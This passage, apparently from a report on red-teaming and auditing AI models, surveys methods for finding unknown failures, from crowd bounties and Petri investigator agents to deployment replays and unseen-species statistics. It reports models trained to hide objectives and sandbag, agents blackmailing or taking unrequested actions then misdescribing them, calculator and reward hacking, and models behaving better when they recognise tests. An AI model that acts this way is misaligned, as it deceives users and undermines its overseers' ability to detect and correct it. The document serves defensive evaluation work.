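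The designers paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to find pages that the classifier would misclassify. Workers earned 1 cent for every five addresses they submitted and up to 50 cents for each error they found. In the first version, they waited minutes or hours for human judges to check each page, so they could not tell whether they were doing well. The designers then showed them the classifier's output immediately. Workers began submitting harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find, and some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final version had a separate task for each kind of error and paid more for errors on which the classifier had been more confident.

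In the hate speech task, the classifier misclassified 27 percent of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9 percent of an ordinary sample spread across confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were over 25 percent and 16 percent. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been completely confident. The errors also formed patterns that a new classifier could learn.

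The comparison favours the game because workers saw the classifier's label before submitting a page and could discard pages it had labelled correctly, while people checking the ordinary sample had to count every page. The percentages therefore don't show which method finds more errors per hour of work.

### Bug bounties, public events and varied experts

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each flaw they report. Beat the Machine suggests that a flat reward will attract the easiest finds. If every report earns $500, a variation on a known jailbreak that takes five hours pays $100 an hour, while an unfamiliar behaviour that takes 100 hours to find pays $5 an hour. The reward for the unfamiliar behaviour would have to be $10,000 to match the hourly rate for the jailbreak.

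A bounty also needs a rule for what counts as a flaw. The rule can be clear for a known problem, such as hate speech on a web page, but a developer cannot announce a prize for a specific behaviour it has not anticipated. It can instead let judges pay for serious findings outside the announced categories. Even then, participants will mostly test the public version of the product, with its safeguards on, and developers have good reasons not to invite a crowd to test whether a model can help make biological weapons.

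Public events bring in many people for a short time. In the 2020 CATS4ML challenge, participants earned rewards for finding images that leading classifiers got wrong, and *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes the kinds of failure they found. Such events suit problems that anyone can recognise. If 500 people each hold six varied conversations with a model, the group has a 95 percent chance of encountering a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, but will probably miss one that takes 20 hours of preparation to bring out.

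Experts can spend longer searching, but a team gains little from adding people who think alike. If each of five programmers has a 2 percent chance of noticing a fault in how a model handles drug doses, the chance that at least one of them notices it is about 10 percent. Replacing one programmer with a pharmacist who has a 40 percent chance of noticing it raises the team's chance to about 45 percent.

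Researchers have tested human investigators by training a model to have a hidden flaw and asking teams to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites two such exercises from 2025. In Marks and colleagues' exercise, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective related to gaming its training rewards. In Taylor and colleagues' exercise, access to only the models' inputs and outputs was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests. Free exploration by conversation may therefore miss a model that hides an ability. These exercises are hard to repeat because the participants know the answer afterwards.

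### Grouping data before sampling it

Crowd workers in Beat the Machine had to decide where to look. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) proposed an algorithm to direct the search, which left people the simpler job of checking individual items. The researchers described it as the first algorithmic approach to the problem.

The main example is a classifier trained on photographs of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour perfectly separates the dogs from the cats in these photographs, so the classifier may rely on it and confidently label a white dog as a cat. The algorithm looks for such errors in three steps.

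1. It collects all the items to which the classifier has given one chosen label, such as "cat", with a confidence above a threshold. The experiments used 0.65.
2. It groups items that have similar features and similar confidence scores. It builds the groups one at a time, favouring those that cover many remaining items, hold together well and have a short description.
3. A person checks one item from each group. After that, a version of the upper confidence bound chooses the next group. An error earns a reward of 1, and the algorithm subtracts a small amount for the cost of each check.

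This version differs from the standard one because each group contains a limited number of items. Once a person has found most of the white dogs, the group's past success overstates what is left. The algorithm therefore gives an old result a weight of

(items left in the group now) / (items left when the person made the check).

In a group of 100 photographs, a check made when 90 were left to sample counts half as much when only 45 remain. The check keeps its full weight if nobody has sampled the group since. The same idea would help a red team that is running out of easy problems in one area.

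Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, sentences labelled as objective or subjective, Amazon reviews, and 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. In each case the algorithm could check a fifth of the confident predictions. On the pictures, it checked many white chihuahuas and brown dogs but few white cats, which the classifier had seen in training. Their bandit rule had the lowest regret on every collection except the Amazon reviews, where it came a close second. The whole method also beat random checks, checks of the least confident predictions, and a search for items unlike the training data.

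These results depend on errors occurring in clusters that the available features can describe. The researchers created such clusters in three of the collections by removing particular groups from the training data. The method also needs a collection that contains examples of the problem. If the pictures included no white dogs, it could not find that the classifier mislabels them.

The original reward also counted the 200th white dog as much as the first brown one. Bansal and Weld changed it to favour errors that represent more of the data, which encourages the search for new blind spots, according to *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024). But *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) reports that checking the least certain predictions did better by that measure, and argues that this exposes a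 fault in the measure. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a method that combines algorithms and crowds by showing workers a simple rule that approximates the classifier's confident decisions.

A team testing a language model could group past conversations by subject, language and tools, then sample from every group. The team would have no single confidence score to rely on, and an expert might need an hour to check one conversation instead of a few seconds.

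### Models that invent tests

A newer method creates test items as well as choosing among them. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had a "scientist" AI model invent tasks for a "subject" model. The same model can fill both roles.

The search starts with an archive of a few trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist receives a random selection from the archive and writes a new family of tasks in code, with instructions and a way to score the answers. It checks the code for mistakes and adjusts the difficulty if the tasks are too easy or too hard for the subject. The subject then attempts the tasks several times. The system records an ability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails.

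To judge whether a proposal is new, the system turns the proposal's description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It retrieves the nearest tasks in the archive and asks the scientist whether the proposal is "interestingly new" compared with them. Because the comparison covers only archived tasks, a task can count as new even if every human tester already knows it.

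With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks that passed this filter. A clustering program sorted them into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming, law and creative writing. Each task cost about 10 cents, so the whole run would have cost roughly $500 even if every round had cost that much.

Some of the results were surprising. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but made a mistake in a sequence of three arithmetic operations. In another task, it had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat". It did the first two but didn't replace "dog".

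Lu and colleagues asked people to check the tasks and the scores. The raters considered 92.2 percent of the tasks clear and valid. Their judgements of the answers agreed with the automatic scores at an F1 of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. F1 combines the share of positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives that are found. Agreement was lower on very difficult tasks, where a new ability is most likely to matter. The automatic judge also scored somewhat too leniently, which hides failures.

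About one proposal in five was still new after 5,000 rounds, so the search had not exhausted what GPT-4o could do. But the novelty filter does not favour dangerous tasks over harmless ones. If one new task in 500 pointed to a serious danger, the run would contain two or three such tasks, and someone would have to recognise them among 1,330. The system can write a summary report, but Lu and colleagues found that people still chose better examples than it did.

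The experiments also used only single questions and answers in text, so they could not have revealed an agent that deceives a stranger over several days. A scorer that checks only final answers would miss false claims about how the model reached them, such as those o3 made.

### How Petri probes a model

Investigator agents hold whole conversations with the model under test. Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025 and says it has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute's red team now run the project, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

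A researcher writes a "seed instruction" in ordinary language, such as one to test whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. An auditor model plans the scene, plays the user, and invents the tools and their results. It can send messages to the target model, write the opening words of the target's reply, or go back to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript on qualities such as deception and flattery, so that people can read the worst transcripts first. Anthropic says that testing an idea this way takes only minutes of hands-on effort.

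Its first trial used 111 seeds on 14 models. In one set of scenes, models working as agents in fictional companies came across evidence of wrongdoing, and some tried to report it to outsiders. They sometimes did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Varying one detail at a time showed that models reported much less when their instructions gave them less freedom to act.

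Reading the transcripts can reveal combinations of behaviors that no single score measures. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. The transcripts showed that the model repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misdescribed them when questioned.

The new version also tried to make the scenes more realistic, because models that recognise a test may behave better than usual. A classifier flagged implausible messages for the auditor to rewrite, and people revised the seeds. Among Claude models, the two changes together reduced stated awareness of testing by a median of 47 percent. But several models also took less unrequested action. The researchers think some models missed the temptations because they were too well hidden among ordinary material. A lower score could therefore mean either that a model behaved well or that it never noticed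 the opportunity to misbehave.

Petri 2.0 has 181 seeds, each based on something a person thought might go wrong. The developers recommend drawing ideas from many sources, including real incidents and situations that may matter only for future models. A seed sets up a situation but doesn't determine how the target responds, so a transcript can still show unexpected behavior. But if nobody writes a seed about drug doses, the tool probably won't test them.

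### How often agents find planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with known faults to measure how well investigator agents work. They took 14 behaviours, such as withholding information from people who might harm animals or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions, and trained each into four versions of the same base model. They then trained the models not to disclose these behaviours when questioned.

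The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run it questioned one model, writing about 25,000 tokens of its own before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tools available to the investigator | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
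| Conversation and summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Conversation and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Conversation and automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Conversation and automated text completion | 58.0% |

Prefilling means writing the start of the model's reply. User sampling has the model write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue plain text outside any conversation. All three can reveal traces of training that the model hides when it answers as an assistant. They helped only when a second model wrote a varied set of prompts for them. When the investigator had to operate the tools alone, its success rate stayed at about 35 percent, partly because it often didn't use them. It never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

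Petri's summaries helped some searches and hurt others. With them, the investigator found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it found the concern for animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Investigators that read the summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as the others. Half of them used those questions to check ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that the others rarely raised. Petri's standard seeds focus on high-stakes sabotage, so they were a poor match for many of the planted behaviours.

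Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across all tools ranged from 51 percent on the easiest type of model to 22 percent on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which type best resembles a future model that develops a fault on its own.

A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. If there is a 10 percent chance of such a behaviour, and the search would find it 35.5 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 6.7 percent. If the search would find it 58 percent of the time, the chance falls to 4.5 percent. These figures are optimistic for a real model, because an investigator that makes ten guesses gives its team at least nine false leads, and the team has no answer key to check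 which guess is right.

People working with auditing agents may do better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person with an auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, those three models had not been trained in concealment, and detecting three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37 percent.

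### How the auditor's context changes the result

The score from an automated audit also depends on what the auditor reads beforehand. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test coding agents for three behaviours: following harmful instructions mixed in with innocent ones, giving in to a user who insists on a bad change, and reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task. They combined two auditor models with two targets and ran most combinations 20 times under each condition.

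When the auditor could read a real software project for inspiration, reward hacking scores fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another, on a scale from 1 to 10. In the other two pairings, the scores were already near the minimum. When the auditor could instead read records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, scores rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

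Most of the rise also appeared when the auditor read only the benchmark's abstract and no records, so the rise doesn't show that the records revealed the target's weaknesses. The abstract may have given the auditor a better idea of how to set up an impossible task. When Slater and colleagues framed the behaviour differently, the records had no such effect. Neither the records nor the abstract had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours.

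A team that ran only the default version of the audit with the 1.7 score might have concluded that the target almost never cheats. The target was the same in every condition, so the score measured both the auditor's skill at creating a temptation and the target's tendency to give in to it. A team should keep the auditor and its materials the same when comparing models, but vary them when searching for unknown problems, because a low score may only mean that one auditor failed to find an effective test.

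### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Real users create situations that neither testers nor models would produce. Skapars and Manino (2026) point out in *BLOOM-WILT* that a released model handles far more conversations than any test can simulate. OpenAI notes that developers usually build tests with particular behaviours in mind.

OpenAI's replay method, which produced the harassment estimate for GPT-5.6, can also find kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). An automated auditor looks for them in the new model's replies to old conversations. Each kind it finds gets its own grader, which estimates how common the behaviour will be. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic to check the estimates.

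Williams and colleagues applied this to about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They knew of one significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT over that period, which they called calculator hacking, where GPT-5.1 used its web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay audit would have found calculator hacking before release. But the researchers ran that test after they knew about the problem, and finding one fairly common behaviour is weak evidence of how many rarer ones the audit would miss.

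Models are also less likely to recognise a replay as a test. When OpenAI asked a model to distinguish tests from real use, the model labelled about 5 percent of both replayed and real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of conventional tests.

For known behaviours, replays were better at predicting large changes than exact rates. When the rate of a type of prohibited content had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5, replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The forecast for calculator hacking was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the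 live product, which engineers may be able to remove.

Rare problems are harder to find by replaying old conversations. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, replaying a million gives only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. Old conversations also contain few examples of what people will do with a new ability. The published forecasts left out business customers, file attachments and programming agents, so they are least informative about some of the riskiest uses.

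Agents pose a further problem, because an unreleased model must not change live systems during a replay. In a separate experiment on its staff's coding sessions, OpenAI had another model simulate the results of the agent's commands. When that model had the original session, a copy of the code and examples of past results, a judge did no better than chance at telling real sessions from simulated ones.

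Outside evaluators don't have a developer's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers public collections as a substitute. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, which contains ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Replaying 100,000 of them correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An evaluator with three days of access could run such a replay while its experts do other work.

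A replay also lets readers compare a model directly with its predecessor, since both have answered the same message. Readers can focus on what has changed, but they will miss any fault the two models share. Tests from an earlier search can serve the same purpose. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o's 1,330 tasks to the weaker Llama 3 8B, which did especially badly on tasks that needed several steps of reasoning. A new search designed around Llama then produced 1,395 tasks, including a logic puzzle that sent the model into an endless loop. A new search can find failures peculiar to one model that rerunning old tests may miss.

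Researchers with access to a model's internals can compare its activity before and after further training. In work by Minder and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, an AI agent used these differences to infer what a model had been trained on, more accurately than by questioning it. The signal may be weaker when a developer has changed many things at once.

### Patterns in real use

After release, developers can look for problems in actual conversations. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes one such search at OpenAI. AI judges look for conversations in which a user becomes more frustrated or upset, decide whether the model's behavior might be responsible, and quote the evidence. They then group the cases to find common themes.

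In one conversation, the model promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. In another, it answered an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows, and the user lost data. A third user complained after the model ended eight replies in a row by asking whether to continue. Each question was harmless, so a test that scored replies individually would probably have passed them all.

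As a check, the judges compared GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from conversations alone. They found differences that users and OpenAI had already reported, such as GPT-5's cooler tone. The method can therefore detect real changes between models, but this check does not measure how many unknown changes it would find.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. Reading those first finds more violations per conversation but can still miss most of them. If moods worsen in 5 percent of conversations, those conversations would contain only about 10 percent of the violations. This method is particularly likely to miss harms that don't upset the user. The sycophantic GPT-4o update pleased many of the people it flattered, and a victim of fraud is usually not in the conversation at all. The judges did flag a request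 to rewrite a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams, but only because the user seemed distressed, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

Anthropic's Clio system also groups real conversations. It uses a model to summarise them, then clusters the summaries so analysts can see broad patterns without reading individual chats. Grouping by subject doesn't depend on anyone being unhappy, so it can complement a search based on mood. Both methods find problems only after people have encountered them, so they are more useful for extending the list of dangers to test for in the next model than for deciding whether to release this one.

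### Dividing the reserve among the methods

These methods find different things, so a team should usually spread its reserve over several of them. Suppose the reserve is 100 hours of people's time, including time reading transcripts, and there are three kinds of unlisted danger with a risk weight of 10 each. For simplicity, each kind can be found by only one method. The last two columns follow from Koopman's rule, and all the other numbers are invented.

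| Kind of danger | Method | Average hours to find it | Best number of hours | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd behaviour in everyday conversations | Replays | 10 | 24 | 0.9 |
| Harmful actions in unusual situations | Investigator agents | 30 | 38 | 2.8 |
| Abilities that only a specialist would recognise | Free exploration by experts | 50 | 38 | 4.7 |

The search reduces the total risk from 30 to 8.4. An equal split would leave 8.8, while spending all 100 hours on investigator agents would leave 20.4. Using all three methods matters much more than the exact shares, which helps because nobody has measured the average hours for real unlisted dangers. In practice the methods overlap, so concentrating on one would add less to the remaining risk than it does here. A team that lacks the data or specialists for one method can therefore give that method's hours to the others and still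 find some of what it would have found.

Replays can run first because they need little human time once the system exists. Experts should probably explore before they read what the agents have found. In AuditBench, investigators that read Petri's summaries asked fewer questions of their own and missed behaviours they would otherwise have found. Those investigators were AI models, but people also tend to follow the first lead they receive. After the experts have explored, the team can turn their suspicions into seeds and have agents try many variations of each. A bounty is better suited to the months after release because it needs time to attract people.

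The team should also reserve some hours to follow up on vague suspicions, such as the unease that some OpenAI staff felt about the GPT-4o update.

### Blind spots that models pass on

One objection to automated searches is that a model can only test for dangers it can generate. If the auditor was trained on much the same text as the target, it may overlook the same things. Anthropic accepts that using current AI systems as auditors "imposes some fundamental limits" on Petri's tests.

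Lu and colleagues' results support part of this objection. When they repeated the search with the same model as the scientist, they got a similar collection of tasks each time. They took this as evidence that the method is reliable, but it also suggests that a scientist will keep missing whatever it missed before. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, the search produced 2,873 tasks in 46 groups. These included most of the subjects in GPT-4o's tasks and added stranger ones, such as a language for creatures that communicate by echoes. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientists.

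Using several models helps less the more blind spots they share. Suppose one model misses 40 percent of the problems in a system. If a second model misses the same proportion independently, the two together miss only 16 percent. But suppose half of the first model's misses are problems that no current model would recognise, and only the other half are independent. Two models then miss 25 percent, and adding more current models can't bring the figure below 20 percent.

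Replays partly provide this, because real people wrote the messages. But a model still grades the replies. Williams and colleagues, for example, used a GPT-5 model to grade other models in the GPT-5 series. A team can test for shared blind spots by having people read a random sample of the conversations that the automated judge passed. If they find problems the judge missed, the team knows what kind of mistake to look for in the rest.

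Human testers also overlook things, and models can sometimes find what they miss. For example, few testers would think to check whether a model that can solve a 17-clue riddle can also do a three-step sum. Human testers are useful because they make different mistakes from models, but this advantage shrinks as they rely more on AI to suggest what to try.

AuditBench can't show how serious the problem is, because its researchers chose all 14 planted behaviours. An agent that finds 58 percent of the faults that AI researchers think of may find a much smaller share of the faults nobody has thought of. In a fairer test, people from outside the field, such as nurses, accountants or fraud investigators, would propose the faults without revealing them to whoever designs the search.

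## Estimating what was missed and deciding when to stop

When testing ends, a team can get some idea of what it missed from how often each problem turned up. If the last sessions kept turning up the same problems, the team has probably found most of what its methods can find. If many problems turned up only once, others probably remain.

### Problems seen only once

The Good-Turing estimate makes this precise. It grew out of Alan Turing's work on the German Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The chance that the next test reveals a new kind of problem is roughly

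(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of tests).

Suppose a team holds 500 independent sessions with a model, and 25 kinds of problem turn up in exactly one session each. The next session has about a 5 percent chance (25/500) of revealing a new kind. Sessions that found nothing count towards the 500.

The formula works because a kind of problem that occurs with probability *p* per session has a chance of *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ of appearing exactly once in *n* sessions. Dividing by *n* gives its average contribution to the once-seen share, *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that the same kind doesn't appear in *n* sessions but does in the next is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is almost the same if the problem is rare. When these values are added up over all kinds, the once-seen share is slightly larger on average than the chance of something new.

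A single estimate can still be far off. If another ten kinds appeared exactly twice, the usual approximation gives a standard error of √(25 + 2 × 10 − 25²/500) / 500, or 1.3 percentage points, so the true chance probably lies between 2.4 and 7.6 percent.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the formula to software releases. They treat each beta tester's encounter with a bug as a random draw from what future users will experience, and they call the result an upper bound on the chance that a user meets a bug nobody has seen. It is an upper bound only on average. They simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs:

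| Encounters | Average estimate | True average | Samples in which the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |

With 50 encounters, a developer who relied on the "bound" would have underestimated the risk 43 percent of the time. The 89 percent in the last row is less reassuring than it looks, because in about 89 percent of those samples the testers had already seen all 20 bugs, so no estimate could have been too low. In the other samples, at least one bug remained, with a 5 percent chance of turning up in the next encounter. The estimate would have covered that risk only if testers had seen at least five bugs exactly once, and the average was 0.6. A team that wants a bound for its own single round should use the upper end of its range, 7.6 percent in the example above, instead of the central figure.

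The formula also needs a record of every encounter. Suppose the team found 41 kinds of problem in 500 sessions: 25 once, 10 twice, 4 three times and 2 four times. If its bug tracker merges duplicates, all 41 appear to have occurred once, and the estimate rises from 5 to 8 percent. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas used simulations partly because public bug archives have this fault.

Fixing a known bug can expose users to others it was hiding, so the team has to test the repaired version and calculate the estimate again. The same applies when a developer patches a model's safeguards halfway through a round. If nobody has discovered a bug, the estimate already allows for the bugs it hides, since a user has to get past it to reach them.

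### Species, branches and kinds of behaviour

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the estimate to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. Böhme compares the tool to an ecologist catching insects in a rainforest, where each input is an insect and the path it takes through the program is its species. In trials on six programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, the estimates became more accurate as the tool ran more inputs.

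This approach also works before the tool has found any bugs. A new bug is a new behaviour, so the chance of seeing a new bug is no higher than the chance of seeing any new behaviour. A red team could likewise sort all of a model's responses, including harmless ones, into kinds. If only 1 percent of further sessions would show a new kind of response, at most 1 percent would show a new kind of harm, provided the sorting separates harmful responses from harmless ones.

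One session can reveal several new kinds at once, which inflates the estimate. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary program whose hundredth test enters a long, unexplored section and raises the number of once-seen pieces of code from four to 1,021. The Good-Turing estimate is then 1,021/100, or 10.2, which cannot be a probability. The paper instead counts the tests that contain at least one once-seen piece, which gives 3/100. On real programs, a tester who relied on the ordinary estimate would have wasted about seven times as much time before stopping. In the red-team example, if the 25 once-seen kinds came from only 15 sessions, the estimated chance of a session revealing something new would be 3 percent instead of 5.

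The estimate of what was missed also depends on how finely the team divides its finds. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, used a related measure on data from wearable motion sensors. When they split 14 activities into 78 combinations of activity, tilt and intensity, the share of situations with too little data rose, although the data had not changed. Similarly, a red team that counts every wording of a jailbreak as a separate kind will always seem to have much left to find, while a team that files everything under "jailbreak" will seem to have finished. The team should therefore choose its categories before testing, with one for each kind of problem a developer would fix separately.

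Pal and colleagues also propose weighting situations by harm. Suppose 24 of the 25 kinds seen only once do 1 unit of harm each and the other does 100. The expected new harm per session is (24 + 100)/500, or about 0.25 units. The 100-unit kind accounts for four-fifths of that figure, so the weighted estimate is far less certain than the unweighted one.

### What more testing would find

In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya and then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return trip would find. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, examines ways to answer such questions. For a second trip no longer than the first, the standard choice is the Good-Toulmin formula:

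new kinds = *r f*₁ − *r*² *f*₂ + *r*³ *f*₃ − …

Here *r* is the length of the second trip divided by the length of the first, *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen once, *f*₂ the number seen twice, and so on. For the team with 41 kinds, another 250 sessions would reveal about 12.5 − 2.5 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 10.4 new ones. Another 500 would reveal 25 − 10 + 4 − 2 = 17, compared with 41 in the first 500.

The formula breaks down for longer forecasts, which need extra assumptions about how common the rare kinds are. For 2,000 more sessions, *r* is 4 and the formula gives 100 − 160 + 256 − 512 = −316. Eriksson also recommends treating days of collecting, rather than individual butterflies, as independent, because similar species live close together. For a red team, the natural unit is the session.

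The decline from 41 kinds to 17 is typical. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed more than four years of computing time on almost 300 programs. Doubling the number of machines let a fuzzer find the same bugs in half the time, but finding each additional bug in a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines again. In their hypothetical example, Google finds nothing in a month on 25,000 machines, then finds five critical bugs in a month on 2.5 million. After Google fixes those, an attacker with the same tools would need 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

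This is because some problems are far rarer than others. If one occurs in 1 test in 100, another in 1 in 200, another in 1 in 400 and so on, doubling the number of tests reveals about one more problem. Suppose each doubling of a red team's hours reveals three new problems. Each new problem then takes about 33 hours to find between hours 100 and 200, and about 267 between hours 800 and 1,600.

Other evidence partly supports this pattern. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which the amount of code reached grew roughly with the logarithm of time. However, *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that well-coordinated machines sped up the search by a factor greater than the number of machines, which this pattern does not allow for.

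Changing methods can also turn up new failures after the old method stops finding them. *FunFuzz* (2026) describes a 24-hour comparison in which one fuzzer levelled off early while another kept finding new failures in the same compiler. *FishFuzz* (2022) reports that a new tool took less than a day to find a bug in a program that earlier researchers had tested for the equivalent of eight weeks. When new finds stop, the team's current method is nearly exhausted, and the team should try a different one before concluding that the area is safe.

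### Comparing the finds of two teams

A second team provides another way to estimate what is hidden. Suppose two teams test the same model separately. One finds 20 problems, the other finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's problems. If it also found half of all the problems, the total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

If one team finds 20 problems and another finds 15, with 10 found by both, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so an estimated five remain. This method is called capture-recapture, and ecologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) also describes Chapman's correction for small counts, which here gives 21 × 16 / 11 − 1, or 29.5. The standard error is about 3.4, so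 anything from no hidden problems to 11 would fit the data.

The estimate is too low when the teams think alike. Suppose a model has 20 obvious problems and 20 obscure ones, and each team has an 80 percent chance of finding each obvious problem and a 10 percent chance of finding each obscure one. Each team finds 18 problems on average, and 13 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25. The teams have found 23, so they would conclude that two remain, when 17 do. The large overlap shows only that both teams are good at finding the obvious problems.

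A team cannot detect this error from the lists alone. Theodoro used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from computer logs. In one simulation, the logs lost records 20 percent more often for actions that another source could not detect. The 95 percent interval was then barely wider than before, but it contained the true number only 19 percent of the time.

Sources that fail for different reasons give better estimates. In a live test, Theodoro repeatedly shut down the components that carried two sets of logs, so both lost records together. After excluding 23 runs because of faults, Theodoro found that the interval based on those logs alone contained the true count in ten of the remaining 277 runs. Adding a record of the system's final state raised this to 269. For a red team, this is a reason to compare specialists with investigator agents rather than compare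 two groups of similar specialists.

The methods must still be able to find the same problems. If one team tests only cyberattack and the other only fraud, their lists will not overlap and the formula will divide by zero. Errors in matching the reports also change the estimate. If two of the ten shared problems are really different problems with similar descriptions, the overlap falls to eight, the estimated total rises to 37.5, and the estimated number still hidden roughly doubles, from five to 10.5.

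### When testing finds nothing

If a team finds no problems, the Good-Turing estimate is zero, however few tests it ran. The rule of three is more useful in this case. After *n* independent tests without a failure, the team can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 300 such tests, the limit is about 1 percent.

The upper bound on the failure rate is the rate *p* at which *n* tests would have only a 5 percent chance of producing no failures. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a more cautious version that allows for error on both sides and gives about 3.7/*n* at 95 percent confidence.

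A limit of 1 percent is weak for a popular product, because with a million conversations a day it would allow 10,000 failures. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean tests. The limit also holds only if the team recognises every failure. If an AI judge catches only two-thirds of them, 300 tests with no detected failures support a limit of 1.5 percent instead of 1 percent.

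Nazeri and colleagues show that a model can have a proven risk of giving harmful answers even when a sample of its answers contains none. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of text, so someone with access to those probabilities can multiply them to get the probability of a whole answer. Adding the probabilities of all the harmful answers found so far gives a lower bound on the true rate of harmful answers. The search for these answers can be biased, because missing some only makes the bound less informative.

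### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A model may refuse a request almost every time and still comply once in a million answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities to forecast failures that testing has not yet produced. They estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each request in a small set, then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to a much larger set of requests.

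The pattern comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. If *p* is the probability of a harmful answer to the worst request, −ln *p* should shrink by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In this invented example, the team tested 1,000 requests and forecast the last two rows.

| Requests | −ln *p* for the worst request | Chance of a harmful answer |
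|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

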